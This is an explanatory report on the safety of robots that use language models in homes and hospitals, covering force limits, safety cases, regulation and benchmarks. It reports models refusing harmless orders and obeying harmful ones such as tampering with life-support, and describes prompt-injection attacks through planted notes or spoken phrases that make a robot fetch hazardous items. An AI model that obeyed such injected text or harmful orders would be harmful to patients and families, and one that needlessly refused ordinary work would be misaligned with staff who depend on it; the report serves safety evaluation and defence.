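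The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from the standard ISO 13855, which uses 2 metres per second for a reaching arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). A wheeled robot can brake, but a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and its position in its stride, according to the same study. Engineers can base a stopping distance on the worst stop they observe, but the study doesn't treat that distance as certified.

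Keeping this distance also slows the robot's work. In the manufacturing study, a monitor that recalculated the protective distance ten times a second increased production time by 11%. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, try to avoid unnecessary stops by using a person's acceleration to predict how close the person would come during the robot's worst-case stop. A factory can mark the floor and train its workers, but a toddler in a kitchen won't follow floor markings or move as predicted.

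### Force limits at the bedside

A robot can't stay 1.83 metres from a patient while it straightens her pillow. For work like this, engineers allow contact but limit how much it can hurt. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the limit depends on the part of the body, the force it can take and how much it gives under pressure. If $F_{\max}$ is the greatest permitted force and $k$ the stiffness of that part of the body, a simple spring model gives the greatest permitted energy:

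$$E_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

The robot's top speed is then

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}$$

where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the moving part of the robot and the part of the body it hits.

With invented figures of 100 newtons for the force, 25,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness and 10 kilograms for each mass, the energy limit is 0.2 joules and the top speed is about 0.28 metres per second. Doubling the permitted force doubles the permitted speed, so it matters a great deal whose body the engineers based the force limit on, because a force that leaves a factory worker unhurt may tear a frail patient's skin.

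Industrial standards cover both approaches. The 2025 version of ISO 10218 absorbed ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the formula for protective distance is now in a binding annex and the guidance on measuring force and pressure is in an advisory one. A bedside robot relies mainly on force limits, so it would depend on the advisory annex.

Software can enforce a force limit, but an intruder who controls the software can remove it. Weak motors, gears that slip under load and circuits that cap the current don't have this weakness, but they can't stop a gentle movement that spills boiling water.

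A robot that does heavy work needs a high force limit. Holding up a 70-kilogram man takes nearly 700 newtons, seven times the limit in the example. That much force can also hurt him, so the robot's designers can't rely on a low limit to keep him safe and have to control where and when the robot uses its strength.

### The right medicine and the wrong one

Suppose a hospital trolley holds two identical cups, one with a patient's tablets and one with her neighbour's. The robot moves in nearly the same way whichever cup it brings her, so $h(x)$ has nearly the same values and the filter permits both movements.

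Conversely, Kim and colleagues argue that checks that reason about meaning are too slow and unreliable to prevent a collision. A robot that hands out medicine needs both kinds of check. Whether any check stops the robot from handing over the wrong cup depends on how the mistake happened.

| Cause of the mistake | What could catch it |
|---|---|
| A note directs the robot to the other cup | The authorisation gate, if the signed mission names the right cup |
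| The camera misreads the label | A barcode scan that the gate compares with the mission |
| A nurse signs a mission for the wrong cup | A clinical rule, if someone has given it to the plan checker |
| The pharmacy put the wrong tablets in the right cup | None of the robot's checks |

A barcode helps because it replaces a judgement about appearance with an exact comparison. Homes have few equivalents. A family could put machine-readable tags on bottles of medicine and descaler, but anyone who can swap the contents of a bottle can also move a tag.

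### Separate checks or safer models

Kim and colleagues argue that training the model to act safely can't be enough. Training improves typical behaviour, but if the model still makes a mistake, nothing stops that mistake from reaching the motors. Training data also contains few examples of catastrophes, the cases that matter most. Kim and colleagues want separate modules that engineers can test and update independently, including two gates that the model can't bypass, one for decisions and one for movements.

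AuthGuard-R's results support putting checks between the model and the motors. Claude and Qwen followed the attacker at very different rates, but the gate's decisions didn't depend on which model the robot used. A hospital could replace the model without retesting the gate's logic, though it would still need to check that the gate interprets the new model's actions correctly.

One argument for safer models is that nobody can list every way to hurt someone with household objects, and a model may recognise a danger that no rule mentions. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe a trade-off between broad coverage with weak enforcement and narrow coverage with strong enforcement. For example, a limiter on motor current works every time but covers only force, while a language model can consider almost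 anything but nobody can guarantee its answer.

Ramnauth and colleagues also point out that harm can build up through steps that each seem acceptable. Their system uses a second model to monitor the whole interaction and redirect the first model when it drifts. They have used versions of it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They don't claim that it provides an absolute guarantee. A care robot might need something similar, because it could gradually start making all of a resident's choices for her without breaking a rule at any single step.

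Separate checks can block ordinary requests, a problem that safer models could avoid. As with PROTEA, most of the alarms would be false. If one request in 1,000 were an attack like those in Wang and colleagues' test, Llama Guard's check of the plan would prevent about 0.27 harmful acts and block about 217 ordinary requests per 1,000. If newer models follow fewer attacks than GPT-4o did, the check would prevent even fewer harmful acts but still block as many ordinary requests.

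Adding more checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, 1% of those actions get past both. But if both checks use the same map of the kitchen and the map lists the descaler as water, both will miss the error.

The evidence so far favours separate checks for anything engineers can state exactly, such as force, speed, permitted rooms and the barcode on a package. For hazards that depend on meaning, current checkers either miss many attacks or block too much ordinary work, and RuleGraph's better results still need testing on a real robot. Making the model safer is probably a better use of effort for these hazards, as long as the exact limits stay outside its control.

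Designers who switch to vision-language-action models will lose some of these checks. The motion filter and force limits still work without a written plan, but an authorisation gate needs named actions and objects to compare with the mission.

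## What evidence a household robot would need

A force limiter or an authorisation gate may work well in a laboratory, but a family needs to know whether the whole robot is safe enough to live with. Engineers in rail and nuclear power answer such questions with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but for a home robot even the use is difficult to state.

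### What the manufacturer would have to claim

A claim that a household robot is safe is too vague to test unless it specifies the software version, the tasks, the kind of home and the rate of harm the manufacturer considers acceptable. For example, a manufacturer might claim that version 4.2 will seriously injure someone less than once per million hours when fetching objects and doing laundry in homes without stairs. It might also claim that no visitor can get the robot to open a locked cupboard by talking to it or showing it a note. These claims need different evidence because the first is about accidents and the second is about attackers.

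For the household with the grandmother, the six-year-old and the descaler under the sink, the argument would rest on several smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm can't press hard enough to injure a child or a frail adult | Measured contact forces, compared with limits for those bodies | Limits that assume a healthy factory worker |
| A note or a voice can't make the robot hand over the descaler | Attack tests on the physical robot with the exact model it uses | Tests that end with the written plan |
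| Anyone in the room can stop the robot | Trials with children, frightened people and people with dementia | Trials with the developers' own voices |
| An outsider can't take control over the network | An independent security test and a record of prompt repairs | An unrepaired flaw in the company's server |
| The evidence applies to the robot as it is today | A log of versions, with tests repeated after each change | A cloud model that changes without notice |

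A robot could satisfy all five and still scald someone, because even an arm that moves gently can tip over a kettle. An assessor therefore has to check the tests and also look for hazards that the list leaves out.

### Why homes are hard to test

According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), vision-language-action models are difficult to make safe at home mainly because homes are unstructured and people are nearby, and less because of the chores. Unlike a factory, a home has no trained operator and no fixed layout. The risk can change even if the robot doesn't, such as when someone moves the furniture, a new carer starts, or a baby learns to crawl and can reach the robot's feet.

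A household robot would also receive more varied orders than a test script contains. Huang and colleagues report that robots may respond differently to "pick up the red ball from the table" and "grab the red ball off the table". They also note that "move forward" may be safe in an open room but disastrous next to a person. A manufacturer would have to test combinations of wording and situation, but there are far too many to test them all.

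Benchmarks cover some of these combinations. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) presents 91 hazardous household scenes for robots working at a table, based on safety standards and home-insurance surveys, and varies how clearly the instructions reveal each hazard. In one example, GPT-6 Astra recognised a risk but did not act safely when it controlled the robot. The researchers also stress that the results have to account for how well a model can do the task, since a robot may avoid spilling a pan only because it can't lift it.

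*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun et al., 2026) tested whether models can detect a robot's unsafe actions as they happen. Earlier tests often used still pictures or text, which can't show whether a warning would come in time. The paper also introduced a monitor that improved the trade-off between speed and accuracy, but still reported serious bottlenecks in detection.

A robot can't always see the facts that determine whether an action is safe. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) proposes that a robot should work out which physical fact its safety depends on, and look again if its uncertainty could change which action is safe. For instance, if a bottle's label faces the wall, the robot should turn the bottle to read the label before pouring. A safety case could include tests with hidden labels and report how often the robot checked the label before pouring.

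Owners can't judge most of this evidence. They can't tell whether 10,000 hours of testing is a lot, or whether the test homes had children in them. Few people can check the wiring in a kettle either, so they rely on someone qualified to have done it. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) argues that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do under ideal conditions, but nothing about the rare, ambiguous situations that decide whether it is safe. The article's main source works for iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers and would benefit if robot makers bought more of them, but the point about demonstrations is still sound.

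### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting $P(0)$ to 0.05 gives

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show a rate of dangerous failures below one per million hours, a manufacturer therefore needs three million hours without one. A single robot running day and night would take 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 would take 125 days, or about two years if each robot ran four hours a day.

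A failure during the test doesn't end it, but the manufacturer then needs more hours to support the same claim.

| Dangerous failures seen | Hours needed | 1,000 robots, day and night | 1,000 robots, four hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 125 days | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 198 days | 3.2 years |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 262 days | 4.3 years |
| 3 | 7.75 million | 323 days | 5.3 years |

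A robot that meets the target may well fail a test meant to show it. If its true failure rate is half the target of one per million hours, it has only a 22% chance of running three million hours without a failure. At a tenth of the target, the chance rises to 74%.

One dangerous failure per million hours may not be good enough. If 10,000 robots each worked four hours a day, that rate would mean nearly 15 such failures a year.

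Few manufacturers could run such a test today. About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold worldwide in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). If each ran four hours a day, together they would reach three million hours in 107 days. But their combined hours couldn't support a claim about one robot working alone in a home, because these machines have different bodies and software, their makers intend them for commercial and professional work, and many humanoid applications still need a remote operator.

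The hours also have to include dangerous situations. If a robot spends one hour in 1,000 near boiling water, three million hours include only 3,000 of those. Having no failures in those 3,000 hours shows only that the failure rate near boiling water is probably below one per 1,000 hours. Simulation can supply more of these hours, provided that the simulated kettle behaves like a real one. If families report only half of the failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate doubles to two per million hours.

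### What the hours say about an attacker

A long test in ordinary homes estimates an average:

$$R = \sum_x P(x)\, h(x)$$

$P(x)$ is how often situation $x$ arises per hour, and $h(x)$ is the chance that the robot causes harm in that situation. An attacker picks the situation with the largest $h(x)$ and creates it, however rarely it would arise by chance.

Suppose a certain sentence always makes the robot open the cupboard under the sink, and people would say it by chance once in a billion hours. In a test of three million hours, there is a 99.7% chance that nobody says it. The manufacturer could then publish an excellent safety record, even though anyone who later learned the sentence online could use it to make the robot open the cupboard.

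A manufacturer's claims about what attackers can't make the robot do should mostly be limits enforced outside the model, such as "no speech or text can make the arm exceed this force". For hazards without an exact limit, such as choosing the wrong bottle, the manufacturer has to rely on people who search for failures.

### After an update

Failure-free hours are evidence only about the version of the robot that was tested. Samarakoon and colleagues' printed notes worked far more often on some models than on others, so replacing the planner alone could greatly change a robot's resistance to attack. A small update may change it much less, but only testing can confirm that.

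With monthly updates, each version would be replaced long before it had met the target. In 30 days, 1,000 robots running day and night accumulate 720,000 hours, which supports a bound of about 4.2 failures per million hours. At four hours a day, the bound is 25 per million. Updating less often would help but would leave known security flaws open for longer.

A manufacturer that keeps separate evidence for each component doesn't have to repeat every test when it changes the language model. Measurements of a hardware force limit remain valid, as do most tests of an authorisation gate, but attack tests on the planner must be repeated. The manufacturer could also run the old and new planners on the same recorded situations, have people inspect the cases where they differ, and release the update to a few homes before the rest. This would catch many regressions, though recorded situations can't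 show what happens after the new planner makes a different choice.

### What red-team testing adds

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. It deliberately looks for the worst cases, so its tests complement months of ordinary use. One successful attack disproves a claim that the attack is impossible, but many failed attacks are harder to interpret because the results depend on how skilled the testers were and how long they tried.

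A report like the following invented example would be useful to an assessor. Two outside testers spent ten days testing version 4.2 in three furnished flats. They knew which language model the robot used but couldn't see its parameters, and they could speak to the robot and leave text where it could see it. In 1,400 attempts, the planner accepted the attacker's goal 212 times, and the robot completed the act 31 times. Two of those acts involved objects on the hazardous list. After the manufacturer changed the gate, the testers repeated the successful attacks and designed new ones against the changed gate.

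The report should give the goals the robot accepted and the acts it completed, because a more dexterous robot would complete more of the goals it accepted. It should also give the success rate of the most effective attack, the disruption rate, and how well the robot did its ordinary chores under the same settings. The testers should say who paid them and whether the manufacturer could stop them from publishing.

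An independent assessor should see the exact wording of a working attack, but it doesn't need to be public. The same sentence on paper works in every home with that robot model, so publishing it before the flaw is fixed would mostly help attackers.

Expert testers may also miss what an abusive partner or a bored ten-year-old would try. People who support victims of domestic abuse could help plan the tests, and children could take part in tests that use harmless objects.

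A security checklist can reveal that a robot lacks a defence, but it doesn't show whether the defences it has would withstand an attack. Surve and colleagues used their catalogue of attacks and defences to score three humanoid robots, Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, on which defences they had, weighted by risk. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

### What manufacturers have told buyers

When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, it described a soft-covered body of about 30 kilograms with tendon-driven joints, designed to be gentle on contact. Figure, an American competitor, introduced its Figure 03 the same month, with foam where fingers could get pinched, a textile covering and a battery certified to a transport-safety standard. Unitree, by contrast, warns on its G1 product page that the robot is powerful, tells people to keep a safe distance, and advises individual buyers to understand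 the limits of humanoids before ordering.

Soft coverings and light bodies are design features that probably reduce injuries from collisions. But neither launch came with figures for how long the robot ran without failure, how its contact forces compared with limits for children, or how often attacks using written notes or voices succeeded. 1X also described its rules for remote operators, but these concern privacy more than whether a stranger's words could redirect the robot.

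Some companies publish more useful figures. Rainbow Robotics gives a stopping distance for its four-legged robot, which a buyer could use to decide how much floor to keep clear. Google publishes benchmark results for its robot models, but a home robot built around one of those models would still need its own tests.

### The rules in December 2026

No law or standard listed here mentions prompt injection through a note or a television. Several have broader wording that could include it.

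| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Manipulation by ambient input |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, in general terms, if the robot isn't an exempt household appliance |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Applies since December 2024 | Yes, in general terms |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Arguably |
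| EU AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, mostly not directly for machinery | Depends on legislation still to come |
| ISO 13482, service robots | 2014 edition current; revision still unpublished in September | Possibly, under clauses on unauthorised use and cybersecurity |
| ISO 25785-1, balancing robots | Draft | Doesn't apply to homes |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | In force | Only if the weakness counts as a product defect or hazard |

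### European machinery and product law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closest to addressing the problem. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. A visitor's note fits this description well, and after so many published experiments a manufacturer could hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. The same provision covers unintended external influences, which could include a television. Manufacturers must also consider misuse resulting from predictable human behaviour, such as a child giving the robot orders.

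Another provision forbids machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. A laundry robot that followed a note sending it to the medicine cabinet would break this rule. But a manufacturer could define the task as "household assistance", which excludes very little, and a model whose parameters stay fixed between updates may not count as self-evolving.

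The regulation may not apply to home robots. It exempts household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU law on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi is probably exempt, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as a household appliance.

Where the regulation applies, it leaves much of the risk assessment to the manufacturer. Stricter procedures cover machine learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform a safety function, such as detecting people so that the robot can stop. A planner that chooses which bottle to fetch may not fall under these procedures, even though choosing the wrong bottle could poison someone.

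The regulation also has a gap in how it treats updates. It defines a "substantial modification" as one that the manufacturer did not foresee, that creates or increases a risk, and that calls for new protective measures of certain kinds. A manufacturer's planned monthly update could fall outside this definition even if it made the robot easier to manipulate. The regulation does require the manufacturer to keep a log of safety software versions available for five years after each upload, which would at least help investigators establish which version was running.

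If a robot is exempt, the General Product Safety Regulation (EU 2023/988) imposes a more general duty to sell only safe consumer products. Its safety assessment covers protection against malicious third parties whose influence could affect safety. Like the Machinery Regulation, it doesn't specify how many notes a tester should try or what success rate is acceptable.

### Cybersecurity and AI law

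The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products with software and a data connection. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, control access and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must already report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. These duties address the robots with unrepaired flaws and the poorly secured servers described earlier much more directly than they address manipulation through language.

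The Act also requires products to protect commands and data from manipulation the user hasn't authorised. Read broadly, this includes a note that changes the robot's plan. A manufacturer might reply that nobody tampered with any command or data, because the camera recorded the note accurately and the model handled it incorrectly. Until a regulator or court decides, the requirement only arguably covers such notes.

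In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act, which now applies less directly to robots. The law firm Cooley explains that machinery no longer falls directly under most of the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which would have overlapped with the Machinery Regulation. Rules for high-risk AI inside other regulated products, such as toys, start on 2 August 2028, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS also lists. The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, but to the company that develops the model, which may have had no part in building the robot.

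Article 15, one of the high-risk rules, is the passage most relevant to a malicious note because it calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. It must also add duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Until then, only the general wording about malicious attempts applies to a robot that counts as machinery.

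### Standards for service robots and balancing robots

Standards usually turn such general duties into tests. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a manufacturer that follows one formally recognised by the EU can presume it meets the matching legal requirements. The main standard for home robots is the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 13482. A new edition, in final draft as *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace the 2014 version. It excludes medical and industrial uses.

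An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), added clauses on cybersecurity and data protection. It also has headings on autonomous decisions, stopping and protection against unauthorised use, and an annex that links it to the Machinery Regulation. The annex suggests that its drafters expected at least some service robots to count as machinery. A clause on unauthorised use could cover a stranger's spoken order, but it fits a misleading label less well because a label isn't a use of the robot.

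The draft also warns designers to consider whether numbers borrowed from another standard suit elderly people and children. This is necessary because much of the best-developed guidance was developed for factories. Several of the stopping and force calculations in the previous section are based on ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a standard for industrial robots that excludes consumer products and healthcare robots.

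A humanoid has a further problem because cutting its power may make it fall. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, or ISO 25785-1, deals with machines that need active control to stay upright. But it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it was still a committee draft in mid-2026. For homes, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. A family with a walking robot would therefore rely on a general standard for service robots, not the one written for robots that must balance.

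China has acted sooner on humanoid robots. Authorities there approved the country's first six national standards for them in October, to take effect in 2027, according to the Chinese news report *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (新浪科技, 2026). The standards cover what a humanoid should be able to do and how to keep it safe.

### American product law

The Consumer Product Safety Act doesn't require a manufacturer to prove that a home robot is safe before selling it. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall. If a robot handed descaler to a child because it followed a note on the refrigerator, the Commission could treat its susceptibility to such notes as a defect, although the law sets no test for that susceptibility in advance.

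In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission added advanced foreign-made robots to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable risk to national security or safety. New models on the list can't get the authorisation they generally need for sale in the United States, according to *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026), a report by the French trade publication Le Fil Robotique. The rule covers mobile robots that collect detailed information about their surroundings. It doesn't require tests of whether a robot obeys strangers, so an American robot with the same weakness as a banned one could still go on sale.

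### Whether these rules are enough

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, wants US policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding rules, and notes that Agility has a commercial interest in this view. The argument has some merit, because engineers can revise a standard faster than a parliament can revise a law, and a detailed legal test for today's notes might soon be obsolete. The EU's general wording has a similar advantage, because it can cover attacks nobody had thought of when legislators wrote it.

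Critics reply that manufacturers have little to follow in the meantime. Only months before the Machinery Regulation applies, none of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots had been published, according to a guide for Robot Magazine summarised by Le Fil Robotique. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology and that researchers study physical safety much more than cybersecurity. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, considers the Omnibus a reorganisation of duties but thinks its effect will depend on the delegated acts. Until those exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Cooley reports that delays to such standards were the main reason for postponing some of the Act's deadlines.

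The critics have the stronger case on ambient input. Existing laws may be enough to hold a manufacturer responsible after an injury, but none specifies which attacks to test before a sale or what rate of successful attacks is too high. A standard could fill much of this gap without new legislation by requiring manufacturers to test attacks on the physical robot, publish a summary of the results, and repeat the tests after each change to the planner.

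Waiting for accident reports would be a poor way to detect rare failures. If a robot model caused one serious injury per million hours of use, 1,000 robots working four hours a day would cause about three injuries in two years, scattered among homes where nobody may have kept evidence of the cause.

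## What evidence a hospital would need

A hospital can supervise a robot more closely than a family can, because it has trained staff, written procedures and somebody on duty all night. But its patients are frailer, strangers come in every day, and one robot may visit dozens of rooms a day. The evidence a hospital needs depends on the robot's job, and so far most hospital robots do simple jobs.

### Deliveries, telepresence and conversation

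Most robots in care facilities do a single job, such as carrying samples, cleaning floors or talking to people, according to idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026), a German press release. Staff still load and unload the robots that carry samples. One job often doesn't keep a robot busy, so the cost is hard to justify, which helps explain why few robots work permanently in hospitals.

The release describes MuRoC, a project at Berlin's Charité hospital that gives one robot several jobs. The developers are adding an arm, sensors and object-recognition software to Workerbot9, a service robot already in series production. The robot is meant to check the supplies of gloves, dressings and disinfectant in patients' rooms and fetch more from the ward's store, opening doors, cupboards and drawers itself. Nurses spend about 15% of their working time on logistics, so a robot that did this reliably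 would help them. According to Müller's *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*, it is also meant to read stories to patients or offer them crosswords between deliveries. The developers also plan for it to measure heart and breathing rates without touching the patient.

None of these functions requires a language model, but combining them in one robot can weaken security, despite the economic case for doing so. If separate robots did these jobs, the one that tells stories couldn't open a drawer, and the one that carries supplies wouldn't need to listen to patients. If the Charité robot's developers later use a language model for conversation and let it influence task planning, anyone who chats with the robot could affect what it does in the storeroom.

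LKZ's *Ludwigsburger Forscher entwickelt Roboter für Pflege in Krankenhäusern* (2026) reports on another German project, a voice-controlled robot that will bring materials to nurses. Voice control can use a language model or a short list of fixed commands. A hospital should ask which one the robot uses, because a fixed list gives an attacker far fewer ways to manipulate it.

In Italy, a humanoid robot called Alter-Ego is in a pilot trial with patients who have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses them. It is about 1.2 metres tall and moves on two wheels. The Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) developed it with the University of Pisa. A clinician with a headset and a joystick can see through its cameras, speak through it and use its hands. In its autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, it can welcome patients, accompany them around the hospital and ask them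 to rate their pain.

eNCA's *Meet Alter-Ego* reports that an operator was still controlling the robot Alter-Ego in June 2026, and that the team planned to let it work autonomously from July. In mid-November, La Provincia Pavese's *Un robot in ospedale* still described the work as a pilot at hospitals in Milan and Montescano. According to InternetUA's *В італійській лікарні тестують 1,2-метрового робота для допомоги пацієнтам* (2026), the neurologist Rachele Piras stressed that nobody had considered letting the robot give patients their tablets.

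The trial's registry record, which Syfrah reproduces, describes plans for 40 experiments with staff and up to 40 patients. In some, the robot carries medical records, blood-collection kits or drinks around the ward. In another, it listens for words such as "pain" and "help" and alerts staff. The record mentions speech recognition and natural language processing, which can work with or without a language model.

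This trial can show whether staff and patients find Alter-Ego useful, but it will provide little evidence of safety. All three of its listed primary outcomes are questionnaires about usability and workload. The team will also record adverse events, but even if none occur in 40 experiments, the true rate could still be as high as 7% per experiment. The trial excludes patients in isolation for an infection and patients with moderate or severe cognitive impairment. Those exclusions are sensible in a first trial, but a hospital couldn't assume the results apply to those patients.

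### What studies of care robots measured

*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviewed care robots that use language models or similar systems. Most were talking robots, such as Pepper, in which the model handled conversation and the older movement software was largely unchanged. A few helped people eat, guided rehabilitation exercises or carried out tasks from a limited set of functions. None could continuously observe a room, work out what a person needed and carry out new physical actions in response.

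Two of the reviewed robots worked with patients or staff in hospital settings. In a geriatric day-care unit, researchers added the language model Vicuna-13B to a social robot. Its usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100, and it failed less often to understand people, though the researchers were also improving the robot in other ways. The other robot used a GPT model to talk to patients with osteoarthritis, and its designers limited its answers to approved hospital sources. Someone who manipulated these robots could probably get them to give harmful advice, but the robots have few physical abilities to misuse.

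Qiu and colleagues found that few studies reported how often a robot failed or nearly failed, how often it handed over to a person, or when a carer should step in. In one study that did publish such a figure, the robot couldn't confidently interpret 47% of logged inputs and gave a fallback response. That looks worse than the other studies only because they rarely published a comparable figure. A hospital that picks the robot with the fewest reported failures may therefore choose one whose developers recorded fewer of them.

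Study participants often differed from the people who would use the robots. Non-disabled adults tested a feeding robot, young adults tested guidance for physical care, and some projects for people with dementia excluded them from the evaluation. One study in dementia care compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a physical robot. Participants found the robot harder to use because they had to say its name before speaking to it. If a hospital added a spoken password for security, the robot would be even harder for them to use.

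### Harmful orders in a simulated patient room

A conversation robot can do limited harm, so the more important question is how language models behave when they have physical skills. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 270 harmful orders to each of 72 models. The orders covered nine categories, with 30 in each:

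- delaying the response to an emergency
- discriminating between patients
- physical abuse
- wrong diagnosis or treatment
- violating privacy
- damaging the hospital
- obstructing staff
- stealing supplies
- tampering with medical devices

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the orders but refused to write those in three categories, so the researchers used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for them. This is an early sign that models differ in what they refuse.

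In each trial, the model received a description of its role, definitions of 11 robot skills, and a map of a room containing three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. It then received one order and had to choose a skill or refuse. A simulated server reported every action as successful so the model could continue to the next step. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged each response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke at least one principle.

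The average violation rate across the 72 models was 54.4%, and 37 of the models exceeded 50%. Rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%, so even the best model broke a principle in response to about 17 of the 270 orders. The table gives the averages for six families of models.

| Model family | Developer | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 13.5% |
| Gemini | Google | 28.0% |
| GPT | OpenAI | 36.9% |
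| Qwen | Alibaba | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Google | 64.4% |
| Llama | Meta | 80.7% |

The median was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Hospitals may find the less safe open-weight models easier to use, because they can run them on their own computers, whereas privacy rules can make it difficult to send patients' information to an outside company.

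Hospitals don't have to use a median model, so their choice is slightly less bad than the two medians suggest. The open-weight group includes small and old models, and 14 of the 46 are medical versions of other models. Newer and larger open-weight models had lower violation rates. After accounting for both factors together, an increase of one standard deviation in size was associated with a rate about 10.5 percentage points lower, and a release date one standard deviation later with a rate 13 points lower. But size didn't guarantee safety, since Llama models had high rates even at 70 billion parameters.

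### The orders that models found hardest to refuse

Most model families resisted orders to steal supplies or damage the hospital better than orders to delay an emergency response or adjust medical equipment. Nakao and Takemoto suggest this is because theft and destruction sound harmful, while the other orders resemble normal clinical instructions.

One of the equipment orders is to immediately increase the oxygen from a life-support machine. A doctor might have a good reason to give this order, but it could be dangerous coming from a visitor. An authorisation gate that checks who may change which device would therefore be more useful here than refusal training.

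Delayed responses to emergencies need a different remedy. If someone tells the robot to ignore a sounding alarm and it does, it may not move at all, so neither a force limit nor a runtime monitor that examines proposed actions would have anything to block. The hospital would need a system that detects when an expected action hasn't happened, or an alarm system that reaches staff without going through the robot.

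### Medical training, reminders and refusals

Training a model on medical material does not reliably make it safer. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with the general models they were based on. The violation rate was lower for the medical model in only seven of the pairs, and the average difference of 3.4 percentage points could be due to chance. UltraMedical's models had lower violation rates than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher ones. Training a model to answer clinical questions can weaken the refusals it learned earlier.

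The researchers also tested adding two reminders to behave responsibly, one before the model's standing instructions and one after each order, on the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The average rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, too small a drop to make them safe on a ward. With the reminders, the small medical model MedGemma 4B refused 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7.0%. A hospital that added a reminder as a quick precaution could therefore make its robot unusable.

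To measure needless refusals, the researchers rewrote every harmful order as a harmless one of similar length and structure. The 72 models refused 11.9% of these on average, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%. Across all the models, refusal rates for harmful and harmless orders were not clearly related. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, versions with lower violation rates tended to refuse more harmless orders. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%.

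If nurses gave a robot 200 harmless orders a day, a refusal rate of 11.9% would mean about 24 refusals. The real number would probably be lower, because the test's harmless orders resemble harmful ones and most routine orders, such as requests for gloves, don't. But a robot could harm a patient by refusing to fetch equipment in an emergency, as well as by obeying a harmful order, so a hospital should ask how often it refuses harmless orders and how often it obeys harmful ones.

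### How far the benchmark applies

No robot moved in this test. The models received a written map instead of camera images, and the researchers assumed that every skill would work. A real robot might fail to carry out some of the harmful plans, as the clumsier robots did in earlier household tests. It might also perceive the room incorrectly and cause harm while following a harmless order.

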